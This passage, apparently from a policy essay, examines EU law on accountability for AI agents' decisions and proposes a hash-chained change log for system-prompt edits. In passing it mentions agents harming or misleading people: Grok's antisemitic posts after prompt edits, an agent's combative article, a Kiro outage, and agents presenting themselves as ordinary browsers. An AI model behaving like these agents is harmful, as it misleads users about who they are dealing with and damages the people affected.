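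Article 86 is the closest thing in the Act to a right to know who made a decision. If a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

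Data protection law deals with the opposite error, in which a firm attributes a machine's decision to a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal or a refused loan is significant enough, but a refused refund for a $40 heater probably is not. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

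The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a human. The EU Court of Justice limited that tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

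The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The EU judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because OQ could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

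SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas an agent and its approver are usually within the same firm. European data protection authorities reach a similar result for that case in their guidelines on automated decisions, which require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

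The test is how much the human relied on the machine, so a signature alone does not make a decision human. An employee who spent two seconds approving each of 200 recommendations from an agent would not make them human decisions. If Andon Market were in Europe, Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker would probably not count as the decision, because the lab's staff chose between two options and had overruled Luna on a hire. The test is harder to apply when a conscientious reviewer agrees with the agent 98% of the time because the agent is usually right, since the agreement rate alone can't distinguish that reviewer from a careless one. Planting errors in a few cases would distinguish them better.

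The GDPR can also require disclosure of a hidden instruction. People subject to these automated decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that meaningful information means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. "Reject anyone with a year out of work" is such a principle, so a rejected applicant should be told about it.

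She would not necessarily learn that an employee had added it that morning, or which employee. In 2023 the same court heard the case of a Finnish bank customer who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. It held that he could have the dates and purposes of the searches, but the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the employees' own rights did not outweigh his.

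### Compensation for defective software

Member states must put the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the directive imposes strict liability and expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

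The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It would not have helped Moffatt recover his fare or the invented shop's customers get their refunds. It suits cases where an agent controls something physical.

Suppose a heater comes with an agent that adjusts the temperature, and the manufacturer prompts the agent to switch the heater off when the plug reaches 70°C. Customers complain about the heater cutting out, so an employee of the manufacturer changes the figure to 95°C, and a plug catches fire. The manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the heater was safe when it left the factory, because it kept control of the software and introduced the defect later. If another firm had substantially modified the heater outside the manufacturer's control and put it back on the market, that firm would be liable as a manufacturer.

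The victim does not need to know about the edit at first. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the heater was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

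This scheme is weak when a prompt has been overwritten, because the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence at its disposal and the directive does not require it to keep old prompts. The victim would then have to rely on the presumption about complexity. She generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right normally expires after ten years. By the time she sues, the six months of logs required by the AI Act could also be gone.

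It is less clear whether the directive covers an agent that only gives advice. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A shop whose agent wrongly told a customer that a hot plug was safe would cite both the ruling and the preamble. The customer could reply that her complaint is about software that generates dangerous answers, not about a text.

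In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in fault-based claims, including those for other losses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so access to the prompt in a dispute over a refused refund or an unfair dismissal still depends largely on national procedure.

### What firms disclose and what researchers propose

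The best survey of current practice is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Makers of agents for businesses generally leave that disclosure to their customers. The survey stops at the end of 2025, before Article 50 applied, so practice may have improved since.

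Ten agents showed users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. A trace could show that the shop's agent looked up an order and refused a refund. It would reveal the staff's edit only if it also included the agent's instructions and the user could compare them with an earlier copy. Staufer and colleagues observe that an agent built on HubSpot's platform is a joint product of HubSpot and the business that uses it, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed.

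One proposal is to give each agent an identifier tied to a responsible person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version of this, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Some of the technology exists. ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites, so a site can check where they came from. It was the only agent in the Index to do so, and six others presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold verified credentials for agents, including whom they act for and what they may do.

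An identifier would have helped Scott Shambaugh find MJ Rathbun's operator and shown how many Moltbook accounts belonged to one person. It would barely help the shop's customers, who already know which shop they are dealing with. It could expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. A registry that reveals the owner only under a court order would reduce that risk, though criminals would run unregistered agents.

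Another proposal is independent access to firms' records. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has such powers over some agents. It supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Grok fits both descriptions. The office can order a firm to provide access to a system, explain it and retain documents. It can also question staff during inspections and appoint independent auditors. Until a firm complies, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the firm's average daily turnover.

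With these powers, the AI Office could have asked xAI who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 and demanded the original wording. But it may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, which does not generally prohibit a slanted chatbot. The Office's published decisions must also protect confidential information. National regulators oversee small shops that use another company's agent. Separately, the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks.

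### A minimal change log

Identifiers and audits reveal an edit only if someone has recorded it. A change log for prompts needs few fields. The invented shop's entry might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:12 |
| Editor | Employee 417, customer service |
| Approver | None |
| Old text | "Offer a refund if the item qualifies." |
| New text | "Do not offer refunds unless the customer asks twice." |
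| Model version | The developer's exact version name |

A replay test needs the old text, new text and model version, while the other fields show who was responsible for the change. The approver field protects junior staff. Without it, the log would record only the person who typed the line, who could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a manager who had asked for the change.

| Dispute | What this log would settle | What it would leave open |
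|---|---|---|
| The invented shop's refusals | When the rule changed, who changed it and whether anyone approved it | Whether a customer was entitled to a refund |
| Grok's softer answers about Musk, April 2025 | Whether the prompt had changed, which xAI denied | What a new model version had changed, if there was one |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | When staff wrote and withdrew the old lines | How a code update brought them back |
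| Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker | Whether anyone had edited Luna's standing instructions | How far the lab's messages influenced Luna |
| MJ Rathbun's combative persona | Whether the operator or the agent added each line | Whether the operator ordered the article |
| The heaters sold for $4 | Who typed the wrong discount, and when | What the employee meant to type |
| The Kiro outage | Whether anyone had edited Kiro's instructions | Who gave the engineer such broad permissions |

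Adding permission changes and staff messages would settle more of these disputes. A firm could catch changes that arrive through a code update, as xAI's did in July, by storing a hash of the full instructions with every conversation. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. If a conversation's hash matches no version in the log, the instructions changed without being logged.

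Hashes also make it hard to rewrite the log without being detected. The hash function H calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous code: hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). Every day, the firm sends the latest code to a regulator or an outside timestamping service, neither of which has to see the prompt itself. If someone later alters an entry from March, the recalculated codes will no longer match those sent since March.

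### Who should see the log

Companies object that prompts are trade secrets. A carefully tested prompt can be valuable, and a competitor can copy it in seconds. In the phone contract case, the EU Court of Justice held that a firm claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. That is a good model for change logs because it protects the secret without letting the firm alone decide what to withhold.

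Security is a stronger reason not to publish everything. If the shop's prompt tells the agent to refund anything under $20 without asking for the item back, publishing it invites fraud. Attackers can also look for gaps in published safety instructions. Users often extract prompts anyway, so secrecy gives limited protection, but a firm shouldn't have to make attacks easier.

Cost is a weaker objection. A prompt as long as the leaked Claude instructions takes up about 120 kilobytes, so saving a full copy after each of ten edits a day would take about 440 megabytes a year. Staff time costs more, especially if a second person must approve every edit. A shop with one owner could reasonably leave the approver field blank, since there is nobody else to ask. Storing conversations costs more than storing prompts and raises privacy problems, but the change log contains little customer data.

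Telling customers more may achieve little, since few would study a history of prompt edits before asking for a refund. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. The European Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", in which people start to overlook notices they see too often.

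These points favour disclosure only to regulators and courts, but that approach relies on somebody asking. A regulator that supervises thousands of firms will rarely inspect a shop's refund agent without a complaint, and a customer who thinks the agent judged her claim has no reason to complain about its instructions. Publication can work faster. Because xAI had voluntarily published Grok's prompts, an outsider was able to trace the July edit within days. For chatbots that inform millions of people, the public interest in seeing the prompt justifies publishing it by default, with security-sensitive passages removed.

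A better compromise for an ordinary shop would be to require it to keep the log for as long as customers can sue, and to show it to a regulator or court on request. The shop would also add one sentence to each refusal, such as "Our staff set the rules for refunds and last changed them on 9 March." That sentence would reveal almost nothing to competitors, and customers would see it when they have a reason to read it. But it could lead them to blame the latest change for refusals that would have happened anyway, so regulators should test the wording before requiring it.
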